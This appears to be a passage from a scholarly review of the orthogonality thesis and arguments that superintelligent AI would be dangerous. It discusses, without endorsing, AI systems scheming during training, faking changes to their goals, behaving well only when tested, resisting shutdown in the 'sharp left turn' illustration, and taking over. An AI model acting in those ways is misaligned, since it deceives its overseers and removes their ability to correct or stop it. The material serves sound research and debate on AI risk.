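Parfit imagined a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. This preference seems irrational, even though the man has made no mistake about the facts. Parfit specified that he knows an operation on Tuesday will hurt more than one on Wednesday, that he is the one who will feel it, and that Tuesday is only a name on the calendar. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit took this to show that some final goals are irrational in themselves. If so, wanting a universe full of paperclips may be irrational too, and a superintelligence might give up that goal.

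Bostrom's answer was that the man may still plan perfectly, and that a machine with the same failing could be just as powerful.

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, doubts that the man could plan perfectly. He uses the philosopher Sharon Street's version of the case, in which an agent called Hortense schedules painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday arrives she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to stop her future self, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. But her Tuesday self will remember the plan, so she has to outwit someone who knows everything she knows. Petersen says that she seems to change her final goal twice a week. That makes her a bad planner by Bostrom's own account, since he says a good planner tries to keep its final goals from changing.

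Street was defending the preference, and she also imagined a being that could ignore future Tuesdays without the conflict. It feels pain on Tuesdays but, because of a strange evolutionary history, is as calm about it as the Buddha. Petersen agrees that this being is coherent, but he thinks it really wants to avoid distress on every day.

Hortense has trouble planning because what she wants on Monday conflicts with what she wants on Tuesday. Her case shows that some odd preferences make planning harder, but a desire for paperclips doesn't seem to be one of them, since a paperclip maximiser wants the same thing every day.

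### Working out what a goal means

Petersen's main argument is about goals that are too vague to program. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" doesn't specify whether to count staples, paperclips 20 nanometres long, paperclips that would snap at the first use, or simulated paperclips inside a computer. It also doesn't specify whether something still counts as a paperclip if the machine has turned all the paper into paperclips and left none to clip. Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn the answers.

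It is hard to see how an agent could learn a final goal. An agent can discover that an instrumental goal is mistaken by finding that it doesn't serve some further goal, but a final goal has no further goal to serve. If the agent has a reason to revise its final goal, then whatever supplies the reason looks like the real final goal. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and it hasn't learned anything. Petersen proposes that an agent can check a vague goal for coherence, or whether its parts fit with each other and with what the agent knows about the world. People do something like this when they work out what they really want. Coherence is too formal to count as a goal, but it still rules some goals out. For example, a goal that both requires and forbids paperclips under 20 nanometres has to change.

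Bostrom's 2014 book discusses a design that works roughly like this. The AI considers many possible utility functions and weights each by the probability that it is the right one:

value of a plan = sum, over all candidate utility functions, of (probability that the candidate is right × score it gives the plan)

Suppose the AI thinks it 70 per cent likely that only usable paperclips count, and 30 per cent likely that useless ones count as well. Plan A makes 1,000 usable paperclips and plan B makes 3,000 useless ones. Weighted by these probabilities, plan A is worth 1,000 and plan B 900, so the AI chooses A. If new evidence changed the probabilities to 60 and 40 per cent, plan B would be worth 1,200 and the AI would choose B. What it learns about the world therefore affects what it aims at. Petersen admits that nobody knows how to specify what makes a candidate "right", and that the full calculation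 is intractable.

He then argues that coherence leads to ethics. A coherent agent expects its future self to carry out its plans. Software can copy itself and edit its own memories, so a software agent has no sharp line between its future self and a separate successor with the same goal. It will therefore treat its successors as it treats itself. Petersen adds that the same reasoning should apply to its designers. They aimed it at something, just as it aims its successors, so what they wanted helps determine what its goal is. They wanted paperclips for holding paper together, which gives the AI a reason to keep the people who use paper. If the designer was a mad scientist who wanted revenge on her old boss, the AI would see that her goals were connected to other people's. It would eventually look for coherence among everybody's goals, and Petersen thinks that this plausibly is ethical reasoning.

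The backward step, from the agent to its designers, is the weakest. An agent that wants paperclips has a reason to keep its successors on course, because they will make more paperclips. Respecting its designers' intentions doesn't generally get it more paperclips. It would have a reason to respect them if its goal already referred to them, but the argument can't assume this because it was supposed to show it. Similarly, people know that natural selection shaped them to leave descendants, and many of them use contraception anyway. Petersen doesn't claim that coherence is enough by itself. He cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection that a Caligula who wanted to maximise suffering could be thoroughly coherent.

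Petersen gave about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical. He also allowed an exception for goals simple enough for programmers to specify completely in advance, such as making paperclips of an exact alloy, shape and size. If a goal like that could drive a superintelligence, he wrote, "we would still be in serious trouble".

### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis on one reading but object to how people use it. They reconstruct the usual argument for AI risk as follows:

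1. People could realistically build a superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, which here means a risk of human extinction.

They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first it means general intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it, and in the second it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve a given goal. If the meaning changes, the conclusion doesn't follow.

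Müller and Cannon then ask whether either meaning of intelligence could work in both premises. A program that plays Go better than any human is instrumentally intelligent, but it isn't dangerous, because it never considers anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. It would need to step back from the game, as a general does when she decides to lose a battle to win the war. But Müller and Cannon argue that a machine able to step back that far could also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. People who warn about AI risk assume that the machine has the first kind of thought and not the second, and Müller and Cannon see no principled way to separate the two.

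They consider two ways to rescue the argument. The first is that no goal is better than any other, so a machine could not discover a better one by reflecting. They reply that people who warn about AI risk have neither stated nor defended this assumption. The second is that the machine might see what is right but not be motivated to do it. They doubt that a superintelligence without motivation would be a threat. This doubt is misplaced, because a machine could have no moral motivation and still be strongly motivated to win at Go.

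In his reply to their paper, Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could consider the thought that killing everyone would be bad, since people can. But considering a thought doesn't mean accepting it, and greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept falsehoods, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "bad for winning at Go", the thought is false when killing everyone wouldn't change the number of wins, and the machine will reject it. If "bad" means something objective, the machine's response depends on whether the Tall Order holds.

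Häggström thinks a paperclip maximiser usually wouldn't change its goal after reflecting on it because, like Gandhi with the pill, it would judge the new goal by its current one. Dung similarly argues that in most situations a superintelligence has no instrumental reason to bring its final goals into line with morality.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow standard. Häggström answered that a machine that did so had never had paperclips as its final goal. It must have wanted something like "paperclips, until I find something worthier". He later admitted that this answer was somewhat circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal, which is what the critics dispute.

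Müller and Cannon are right that people reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. Häggström thinks this happens because people are confused about what they want, and he doesn't see it as a sign of greater intelligence. But people also have many goals at once and can judge one by the others. A machine with many goals might likewise reflect on them and stop wanting paperclips if it cared about enough other things, but a machine with a single clear goal would have nothing else to judge that goal by. Häggström's reply therefore defends the possibility version of the thesis, but it doesn't show what would happen to a machine with many vague goals as it became more intelligent.

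Häggström credits Armstrong with comparing the possibilities by imagining an AI whose final goal keeps changing until it reaches one that no longer changes. If the orthogonality thesis is true, almost any goal could be the stopping point, whereas if the Tall Order holds, the only one is the goal that morality prescribes. There might also be no stopping point, or a limited number. With a limited number, designers couldn't give an AI whatever goal they liked, but they could try to start it near a stopping point that was good for people.

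### When other agents make it worth changing goals

An agent may also change its final goal because of how others will respond, as in the earlier example of a trading partner that deals only with agents that care about welfare. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström develop this into a general argument in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020). An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine with broad abilities rather than a single skill. They say that an AGI will usually change its utility function only if it expects the change to be an improvement by its current utility function, it cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can see at least part of its utility function.

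Suppose an AGI promises Alice a reward if she cooperates. She can foresee that it will gain nothing by paying her once she has cooperated, so she doesn't cooperate. If the AGI visibly changes itself so that it would hate to break its word, she believes the promise and both of them do better. Or suppose two agents have to agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that visibly couldn't bear to take less than $80 would probably get $80, but two agents like that would get nothing.

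The changes don't always make an agent more honest. Miller and colleagues describe an AGI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave the castle alone if it knows the castle is strong, destroy it if it knows the castle is weak, and raid the surrounding fields if it can't tell. An AGI that can't lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever that is true, so the attacker can infer from silence that the castle is weak, and the AGI loses it half the time. An AGI that everyone knows can lie always suffers a raid but never loses the castle, which may be better on average.

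Häggström's 2021 paper gives a more dramatic example. A more powerful AI, which can read the paperclip maximiser's code, orders it to adopt the goal of protecting ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, the more powerful AI will destroy it and every paperclip it finds. If the maximiser obeys, the other AI will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, as big as Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. Obeying produces more paperclips, so the maximiser changes its goal.

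A series of such changes can end very badly by the original goal's standard. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser ally, and each changes its utility function to value both products equally. A third AGI, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. The alliance could make so many extra thumbtacks by agreeing that this is the better choice by their new shared standard. The former paperclip maximiser now hates paperclips, although each change was an improvement by the standard it had at the time. To prevent this, it would have had to include in its first change a rule forbidding any later change that would be a loss by its original standard.

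Miller and colleagues distinguish three kinds of environment. An AGI far more powerful than everyone around it doesn't need to please anyone, so it keeps its goal. An AGI with a few powerful neighbours will probably make some changes. In the third, many AGIs with the same technology compete for scarce resources, and any that falls slightly behind does not survive. Each can gain an advantage by caring a little less about its original goal and a little more about whatever makes others treat it well. Unless they agree to limit this, the survivors may end up with nearly identical utility functions. One of the researchers teaches this with a story about a famine, in which Lord Voldemort offers to save the 70 per cent of a city's people who injure themselves the most. Unless the people can agree to limit their injuries, nearly all the survivors end up close to death.

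Miller and colleagues present these cases as counterexamples to a "strong" orthogonality thesis, which says that in any environment, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal. The cases don't affect their weak thesis, which says that for more or less any such pair, there is some environment in which the two are compatible. Yudkowsky's strong version is a different claim, about how hard it is to design a capable agent with a strange goal. A paperclip maximiser that gives up its goal in exchange for a mountain of paperclips doesn't contradict him, since its skill at getting paperclips is the reason it changes its goal.

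The paper opens with a story in which people use this to protect themselves. An AGI of about human intelligence realises that its programmers may switch it off, and that they won't believe a promise to look after them. It changes its utility function to include their wishes, and later the flourishing of humanity. By the time it is powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to. But this works only if people make the deal while the AGI still needs them and can check that the change is real, because, as Miller and colleagues point out, an AGI would prefer to fake the change if it could.

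### Competition and the value of intelligence

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 essay that draws on the philosopher Nick Land, makes a broader argument from competition. It argues that among self-improving agents that compete in complicated environments, those that value intelligence and keeping their options open should tend to outlast those that value something like paperclips. The essay accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist, and that a superintelligence could understand human morality perfectly without adopting it.

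One reason is that a narrow goal handicaps an agent. "Paperclip" is a rough, human-scale idea, so an agent whose understanding of physics keeps changing has to keep working out which arrangements of matter count. It also has to stay devoted to paperclips after discovering that the goal was an accident of its training, and refuse changes that would make it more adaptable but less devoted. A rival that values intelligence for its own sake has less of this work to do. The essay's other reason is that means tend to turn into ends. Evolution gave people a desire for status and an urge to explore, and combined with general intelligence, these have produced rockets, abstract mathematics and chess obsessions that ruin people's lives. In Land's view, agents under selection develop drives towards self-preservation and greater capability, whatever goals they began with.

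The usual reply is that a paperclip maximiser would also seek intelligence, as a means to more paperclips. The essay grants this but questions whether such an agent would stay coherent through repeated, radical changes in how it understands the world. That depends on how much effort the agent must spend working out what counts as a paperclip, which the essay doesn't estimate. It might be a tiny fraction of a superintelligence's effort, which would matter only where competition was as fierce as in Miller and colleagues' third environment. One commenter also questioned whether competition favours intelligence at all, since ants are enormously successful and swarms of simple programs that copy themselves and mutate quickly might beat a few very clever ones.

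A winner might also eliminate all its rivals and then keep a stupid goal because nobody was left to compete with it. The essay treats this as the hardest case and argues that the winner would still need intelligence to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't fully predict. That is true, but a paperclip maximiser would need intelligence for the same reasons, so the argument doesn't show that it would give up its goal of making paperclips.

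The essay lists some findings that would count against its argument, including capable models that keep their literal training targets through major changes in how they understand the world, and narrow-minded agents that regularly beat agents optimised for intelligence. It also says that the argument does not guarantee human survival, and concludes that a real superintelligence might be "dangerous, cold, and utterly indifferent to whether we survive".

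Several commenters on the forum LessWrong objected that the essay attacks a claim nobody made. They said the thesis is about which minds someone could design with a deep enough understanding of intelligence, not which minds would emerge from competition. One called it trivially false that competition would produce every goal equally often. Another defended the essay by pointing to Yudkowsky's strong version of the thesis, which says that a strange goal need not make an agent inefficient. If a narrow goal burdens an agent, that would count against the strong version, unless the burden is just part of how difficult the goal is. One participant reported an informal poll in which 14 of 16 people took the thesis to imply little or no relationship between intelligence and final goals. Some people do seem to hold that view, even if the thesis's main defenders don't rely on it, and the selection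 argument is a reasonable challenge to it.

### Values and the problem of relevance

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the August 2026 paper that calls the paperclip scenario unrealistic, also argues from selection but is much more hopeful about people's safety. It describes how evolution gave animals internal mechanisms that stand in for natural selection. An animal that spits out a bitter berry avoids the poison that might otherwise have killed it. Animals have many of these mechanisms. Different situations trigger them, they often conflict, and no single utility function governs them all. They also direct the animal's attention to dangers and opportunities and away from most of the background.

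According to the paper, intelligence can't work without this kind of guidance, because there are far too many possibilities to examine. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns. That makes 30^60 possible sequences, or about 4 × 10^88, more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world is far more complicated than chess. A paperclip maximiser that tried to remove every obstacle would never finish, because it would have to think about hurricanes, termites, rust and software bugs, and about how solving one problem might make another worse. The paper concludes that an agent obsessed with maximising one thing would be too inflexible to threaten humanity.

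The chess example suggests a reply, because the best chess programs play far better than any human while pursuing a single fixed goal. They don't examine 10^88 sequences, because they have ways of selecting the moves worth examining. They select moves only for their bearing on winning, so human welfare plays no part. The paper says such shortcuts are often specific to one kind of problem and may not carry over to others. If so, a paperclip maximiser would need a very wide range of shortcuts, but none would have to include concern for people. It also wouldn't need to remove every possible obstacle, only enough of the likely ones. Language models are a special case, since the paper holds that they learn what is relevant from human writing and absorb human values along with it.

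The April essay predicts that selection will produce AI agents driven to survive and become more capable. The paper predicts that AI will lack such drives, because people select technology for its usefulness to them. The disagreement is partly about who does the selecting. The pressure the paper describes applies to an AI system that exists only as long as customers and developers find it useful, while the pressure the essay describes would apply to one that could obtain its own computing power and copy itself without their permission.

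## 2022 to 2025: the argument that alignment methods fail at superintelligence

Developers don't leave an AI's goals to chance or to competition. They train their systems to be helpful, and the orthogonality thesis alone gives no reason to expect them to fail. Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to fail anyway once a system is far more intelligent than people. Their argument has four premises:

1. A superintelligence could have goals that give human survival no weight.
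2. Training fixes how an AI behaves in the situations it trains on, but not the goal behind that behaviour.
3. A more capable AI meets new situations, in which its goal and its trained behaviour part.
4. Nobody can correct the first serious failure.

If all four are true, a method of alignment could work on every system anyone has tried and still fail on the first superintelligence.

### What orthogonality contributes

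Orthogonality supplies only the premise that indifferent goals are possible. The other three premises come mainly from two 2022 pieces by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI): Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, a long numbered list of reasons to expect disaster, and Soares's *A central AI alignment problem*. An introduction that MIRI later added to *AGI Ruin* names orthogonality, the difficulty of alignment and instrumental convergence as three separate sources of danger. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) also treats the claim that a superintelligence would have the wrong goals as a separate step. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at upward of 90 per cent unless governments intervene aggressively and soon. The possibility version of the thesis can't support any such estimate, high or low.

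The thesis also implies that a superintelligence could be kind, since almost any goal can go with high intelligence. In the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky uses this against people who think that every AI will end up caring only about its own survival, whatever its makers do. *AGI Ruin* is very pessimistic, but Yudkowsky says there that he isn't calling alignment impossible in principle. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that turn out to work. He draws a comparison with neural networks, where most researchers spent decades using a complicated function that made networks with many layers hard to train, although a much simpler one, which replaces negative numbers with zero, works better. He expects the first attempt at superintelligence to rely on the equivalent of the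 complicated function.

Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AI that did not perfectly share human values, as long as it had a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. Soares uses the same standard. Soares calls alignment a normal scientific problem of a kind people have often solved, but he is pessimistic because he thinks almost nobody is working on the hard parts.

Roman Yampolskiy, who co-wrote the 2020 paper on AGIs that change their own goals, argues instead that people could never fully control a superintelligence, whatever methods they invented. More time for research could solve the problem if Yudkowsky is right, but not if Yampolskiy is. Yampolskiy's claim also doesn't depend on the superintelligence's goals, since people might be unable to control even a kind one.

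### From "possible" to "likely"

A critic argued in 2022 that people who worry about AI often skip these extra premises. When challenged, they defend the possibility version of the thesis, which is easy to defend. Afterward, they go back to asserting the independence claim, that we can infer almost nothing about a mind's goals from its intelligence, and conclude that alignment will almost certainly fail. Philosophers call this a motte and bailey. The critic placed a third claim between these two, that there is a substantial chance of an unfriendly AI. This claim is plausible but needs separate evidence, which Bostrom's and Armstrong's arguments about which minds could exist don't provide.

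To find out how common the confusion was, the critic ran the informal poll in which 14 of 16 people took the thesis to imply little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. A second poll with different wording gave nearly the opposite result, with 10 of 13 people choosing answers about what is theoretically possible. Both polls were tiny, and the critic acknowledged other problems. Some people in the first poll may have read "no relationship" as "no strict logical implication", which would make their answer correct. During the second, someone commented that the independence claim was clearly false, which may have discouraged others from choosing it. The critic guessed that between 20 and 80 per cent of effective altruists who knew the thesis took it to mean independence. Effective altruists belong to a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and many of them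 work on AI risk.

The philosopher William MacAskill, describing the scenario in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, wrote that the AI's aims would almost certainly differ from humanity's. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asked in print why anyone should expect, without a specific reason, to hit a tiny target in an enormous space.

The critic argued that nearly everyone who builds AI wants it to be compatible with human life. If friendly motives turn out to be about as easy to instil as any others, most AIs will have them, even though unfriendly ones remain possible. Yudkowsky and Soares don't dispute that developers want this, but they deny that training gives them a way to achieve it.

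### What training leaves open

Yudkowsky argues that training corrects an AI's false beliefs more reliably than its goals. A false belief leads to wrong predictions, which lower the AI's score, so training corrects it. Because there is only one real world to be right about, many different kinds of training push an AI towards the same accurate picture of it. But two AIs with different goals may behave identically throughout training. They would then get the same scores, so training could not favour one goal over the other.

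Training can correct an AI's conduct as firmly as its beliefs. If half the examples reward good conduct, an AI that behaves badly will lose as many points as one that predicts badly. But training only corrects conduct that comes up during training and that developers can recognise as good or bad. According to *AGI Ruin*, human raters make regular, predictable mistakes, so an AI that learned perfectly what raters reward would also learn to exploit those mistakes. Yudkowsky adds that there is no known general way to put a particular goal into a system or to check that it is there.

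Soares uses human evolution as evidence. Natural selection favored ancestors with high inclusive genetic fitness, roughly how many copies of their genes they passed on through their own children and those of relatives. Although this standard was simple and exact, people don't have genetic fitness as a final goal. Soares explains that apes couldn't work out that eating and having sex would spread their genes, so they did these things because they were hungry or because it felt good. When humans became able to do that reasoning, they kept their old motives and invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

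Chapter 4 of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, develops the analogy with sweet food. A taste for sugar led our ancestors to foods with a lot of energy. It now leads people to ice cream, and to sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2025) summarises their claim that you can know how selection or training produced a mind and still have little idea what it will want in other circumstances. Someone who had studied our ancestors would have found it very hard to predict that their descendants would like sucralose. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that an AI which obeys people while it is weak may later invent "its own sucralose version of subservience", something that satisfies whatever drive training actually gave it but has as little to do with obeying people as sucralose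 has to do with nutrition.

They conclude that the preferences of a mature AI are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". This is much stronger than saying that training leaves an AI's goal open. If many goals fit the training, developers can't be sure which one they have instilled, but it doesn't follow that they have almost certainly instilled a bad one. Nor is it obvious that an AI with strange motives must be dangerous, a question that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes up in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*

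### The sharp left turn

An AI whose goal differs from the one its developers intended may cause no trouble while it meets only situations like those it trained on. Soares expects that to change abruptly. He predicts that some team will eventually build an AI that works well in areas far beyond its training, and masters subjects such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world. He calls this the "sharp left turn". The AI wouldn't need specific training for its greatest feats, just as humans reached the Moon without natural selection for rocket engineering. It wouldn't have to redesign itself either, since humans left chimpanzees far behind without understanding their own brains.

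He illustrates it with a fictional company, OpenMind, which trains its AI in many video games and simulations and finds that it reliably pursues objectives that the staff describe in English. They train it to let certain characters remove it from a game, hoping it will also accept being switched off. They teach it not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, so that it will avoid unnecessary disruption. The AI also learns to answer moral questions correctly, including whether to poison its operator's opponent. OpenMind concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI's abilities grow rapidly. Its training not to fool itself about bad news still works, but its training to accept being switched off does not.

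Soares explains this by comparing general competence to a valley with steep sides. An AI learns many of the same lessons about thinking accurately and getting things done from different tasks, just as a child can learn arithmetic by counting either apples or sheep. An AI that learns enough of these lessons slides towards the bottom of the valley from wherever it started. But the use it makes of its competence is a "free parameter", and no equally steep valley leads to the goals its developers prefer. Becoming more competent also tends to damage whatever alignment the AI already had. An AI can get more of almost anything it wants by staying switched on, so the better it reasons, the more its habit of accepting shutdown looks like a mistake. Yudkowsky compares instilling this habit to training a system that is good at arithmetic to make an exception and answer 555 for 222 + 222. The training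 might work on familiar problems, but it would probably break down on new ones.

Soares's view is close to the possibility version of the thesis but goes further. He claims that making an AI capable doesn't also move its goals in the direction developers want. He could be wrong if, for example, an AI learned both to understand people and to care about them from the same training examples.

Soares also says that some encouraging results wouldn't reassure him. He thinks a language model that answers moral questions as well as other questions is not much evidence either way. Chimpanzees follow human cues better than squirrels do, but this doesn't make a cleverer chimpanzee more likely than a cleverer squirrel to give up hunger in favour of genetic fitness. The comparison is fair, since knowing what people think is right isn't the same as wanting to do it. But his position leaves few observations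 that could count against it in advance. Soares admits that this is inconvenient, because people who are sceptical now will probably remain so until it is too late. He says a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. Seeing AI pass certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn might too, although he can't say exactly which thresholds. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* similarly complains that the 2025 book offers an analogy with evolution instead of a theory that data could refute.

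Some people think that alignment generalises further than capabilities do. A later review, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, sets out the arguments on both sides and traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise the AI. If people check each step, the AI will seldom get far from situations in which they can correct it. If it works alone for long periods on problems nobody else understands, it may spend most of its time in situations where they can't. The reviewer is mostly pessimistic but suggests some approaches that might work.

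### No second attempt

Engineers usually learn from failure, but Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that people couldn't do this with superintelligence. He thinks they would solve alignment within a century if they had unlimited attempts, but an AI that killed everyone would leave nobody to try again. He says most of the danger comes from having no second attempt.

Developers can't train an AI not to take over the world by letting it do so repeatedly and lowering its score each time. They have to train it where its mistakes are harmless and hope that what it learns still applies where they aren't. They can try to produce the dangerous problems early, in weaker systems, and study them there. Yudkowsky says this works only if they foresee every problem that matters, produce each one in the laboratory, and find solutions that still work on the stronger system. Some problems may not appear early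 at all. Developers can't observe what a weak AI would do with a real opportunity to overpower them, because it never has one. If it understands that people are testing it, it may behave well for that reason alone.

He also thinks caution by the leading developers would not remove the problem, because computing hardware is widespread and knowledge of algorithms keeps improving. He estimated that two years after one organisation became able to destroy the world, five others would be too.

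The claim that there will be no second attempt is more plausible if progress comes in a sudden leap than if it is gradual. Hanson doubts that all of people's influence over an AI must come early and then disappear. He thinks there might be a long period in which people observe what AIs do and reward some kinds of behaviour over others. Many failures could then be serious enough to learn from without ending the process. Others have suggested to Soares that before a small team had an AI able to kill everyone, a government would have a slightly weaker one and could use it to stop any single AI from taking control. Soares answers that the one time general intelligence developed, the species that had it pulled far ahead of the rest. With machines, humans fly faster and higher than any other animal and carry much more. So this part of the argument also depends largely on the comparison with evolution.

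### Is training like evolution?

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that human evolution provides no evidence for a sharp left turn. Natural selection changes genes, but most of what an animal learns during its life dies with it. Once humans could teach each other, knowledge accumulated across generations far faster than genes could change. Pope attributed our sudden advance to the removal of this barrier to passing on knowledge. He argued that AI training has no such barrier, because it adjusts the network directly and a language model starts with the knowledge that human culture has already accumulated. Soares had encountered a version of this reply by 2022 and chose not to argue the point at length.

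Pope also objected to treating humanity as one system that was trained in the ancestral environment and then released into the modern one. Each person's brain learns anew, and someone who loves ice cream has eaten it and found it rewarding. Ancestral and modern people are therefore more like two systems with different training than one system before and after its release. This considerably weakens the analogy as evidence that a trained AI will suddenly want something new, but selection for genetic fitness still produced creatures who want other things.

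Paul Christiano made a different objection. He argued that natural selection is a relatively weak analogy because people can deliberately shape an AI's training, and that animal breeding is a better one. He thinks humans bred to be friendly and corrigible, meaning willing to let others correct them or switch them off, would quite likely turn out that way across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans carefully ran the breeding programme throughout, he thinks it might not break down until abilities were far beyond those of current humans.

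A member of MIRI's staff, giving a personal view, replied that breeding controls only the traits that breeders are watching. A tiger's prey can't easily tell orange from green, so selection hid tigers from deer but left them conspicuous to humans. Developers may likewise miss some features of an AI and find out only when those features start to matter. Dog breeders know their animals well and have clear aims, yet they couldn't produce the pug they wanted without its breathing problems. Dogs also have a lot in common to begin with, whereas a neural network can become a much wider variety of things. But training can produce abilities that breeding never has in dogs, such as speaking English, because developers can give a network billions of examples of exactly what they want.

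*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) questions whether evolution faced the kind of problem that the analogy assumes. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether a frog that snaps at a fly is aiming at flies or at small black dots. Where most small black dots are flies, both aims produce the same meals, so selection could never favour one over the other. Fodor thought this was a serious difficulty for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope think he was wrong to assume that the frog has one exact aim. In their view, selection only had to produce frogs that behaved suitably in the situations they were likely to meet, and training only has to do the same for AI.

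But creatures sometimes meet situations that nothing prepared them for. Once contraception became available, wanting sex no longer led as reliably to having descendants. By the early 2020s the birth rate had fallen to about 0.8 children per woman in South Korea and about 1.0 in China, far below the roughly 2.1 that keep a population steady. Whatever people's "real" aims are, their behaviour changed in a way that natural selection would have disfavoured. Belrose and Pope's standard is reasonable for an AI that stays in familiar surroundings, but the argument for a sharp left turn is about an AI that enters unfamiliar ones.

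### Hanson's objection

Hanson says that the book's argument proves too much. Human values also change through processes that resemble selection and training, many of them cultural, so on the book's reasoning nobody can predict what our distant descendants will want. Hanson divides those descendants into a small group, "us", and a much larger and far more powerful group, "them". By the same reasoning, they will kill us, and we should prevent them from ever existing. Since this would condemn almost any change in human culture, Hanson concludes that something is wrong with the reasoning.

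Some people he spoke to accepted the comparison but said AI might change faster. He answered that culture also changes fairly quickly, and that he didn't see why calendar time should matter more than the number of events the creatures live through. Others said human desires are much less flexible than an AI's. He thought the difference was smaller, because culture makes people very flexible. He suspects Yudkowsky and Soares think of culture as minor compared with DNA.

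A commenter replied with a comparison to car engines. Most ways of putting iron together don't make a good engine, and random changes to an engine's blueprint will ruin it, but knowledgeable engineers can change the design while preserving what matters. In the same way, the commenter argued, people who value happiness can deliberately create descendants who value it too.

This shows how someone could accept the book's argument and still welcome some kinds of change. It doesn't fully answer Hanson, because nobody engineers most cultural change either. To explain why unplanned cultural change hasn't ended in disaster, the book's defenders have to point to something that every generation of humans shares and an AI may lack, such as a human brain and childhood. That is a reasonable reply, but the argument then depends on how different AIs are from people rather than on a general rule that trained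 minds end up wanting unpredictable things.

### The counting argument

Miles's question about hitting a tiny target suggests another argument for the book's conclusion, called the counting argument, which doesn't rely on evolution. Of all the goals an AI could have, very few suit people, so unless training strongly favours those few, an AI will probably end up with one of the others.

A much-debated version of the argument, which Carlsmith discussed in a long report, is about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training because it expects this to help it achieve some other goal later. An AI that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to score well in training, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since it will do whatever scores well to further that goal. There are therefore "more" possible schemers, which seems to make it likely that training will produce one.

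Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. A network generalises when it gives the right answers to questions it hasn't seen. A network that has only memorised its training examples can give any answers to new questions, so there are vastly more ways to memorise than to generalise.

They illustrate this with a network that learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair is 19,999^100,000,000, which has about 430 million digits. The network trained on only 992 problems. Counting only the assignments that get all of those right shortens the number by about 4,300 digits. Nearly all the remaining assignments give nonsensical answers to other problems, yet real networks learn to add. Larger networks can represent more of these assignments,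 and they usually generalise better.

Networks can also memorise their training data without generalising. Tom Goldstein and colleagues produced networks like this by rewarding them for wrong answers on examples outside the training set. These networks were almost perfect on the training data but scored less than 53 per cent on new data, where guessing would give 50. A normally trained network scored 98.5 per cent. The bad networks were often very similar to the good one, yet ordinary training didn't produce them. So the result of training isn't a random pick from all the networks that fit the data.

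Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that you should treat outcomes as equally likely if you have no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities it gives depend on how you divide up the outcomes. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) demonstrates this with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge, and the problem is to find the probability that a straight line drawn at random from edge to edge of the circle is longer than a side of the triangle. The probability is 1/3 if you choose the line's two ends at random, 1/2 if you choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if you choose the line's midpoint at random from inside the circle. The problem has no answer until someone specifies how to choose the line. Similarly, "most goals are bad for people"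 doesn't give a probability until someone specifies how training arrives at a goal.

Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Several people thought they had refuted only a crude version of the counting argument. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, said that one should count programs rather than patterns of behaviour. Suppose some data points lie on a straight line, and a program is a long string of ones and zeros. If the rule for the line takes 20 bits to write, the remaining bits can be anything, so about one program in 2^20 will follow the rule. If listing the points individually takes 50 bits, only about one program in 2^50 will memorise them. Programs that follow the rule therefore outnumber those that memorise the points by 2^30, or about a billion, to one. Counting programs favours simple rules, as real networks do,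 so the comparison with memorising no longer discredits the counting argument.

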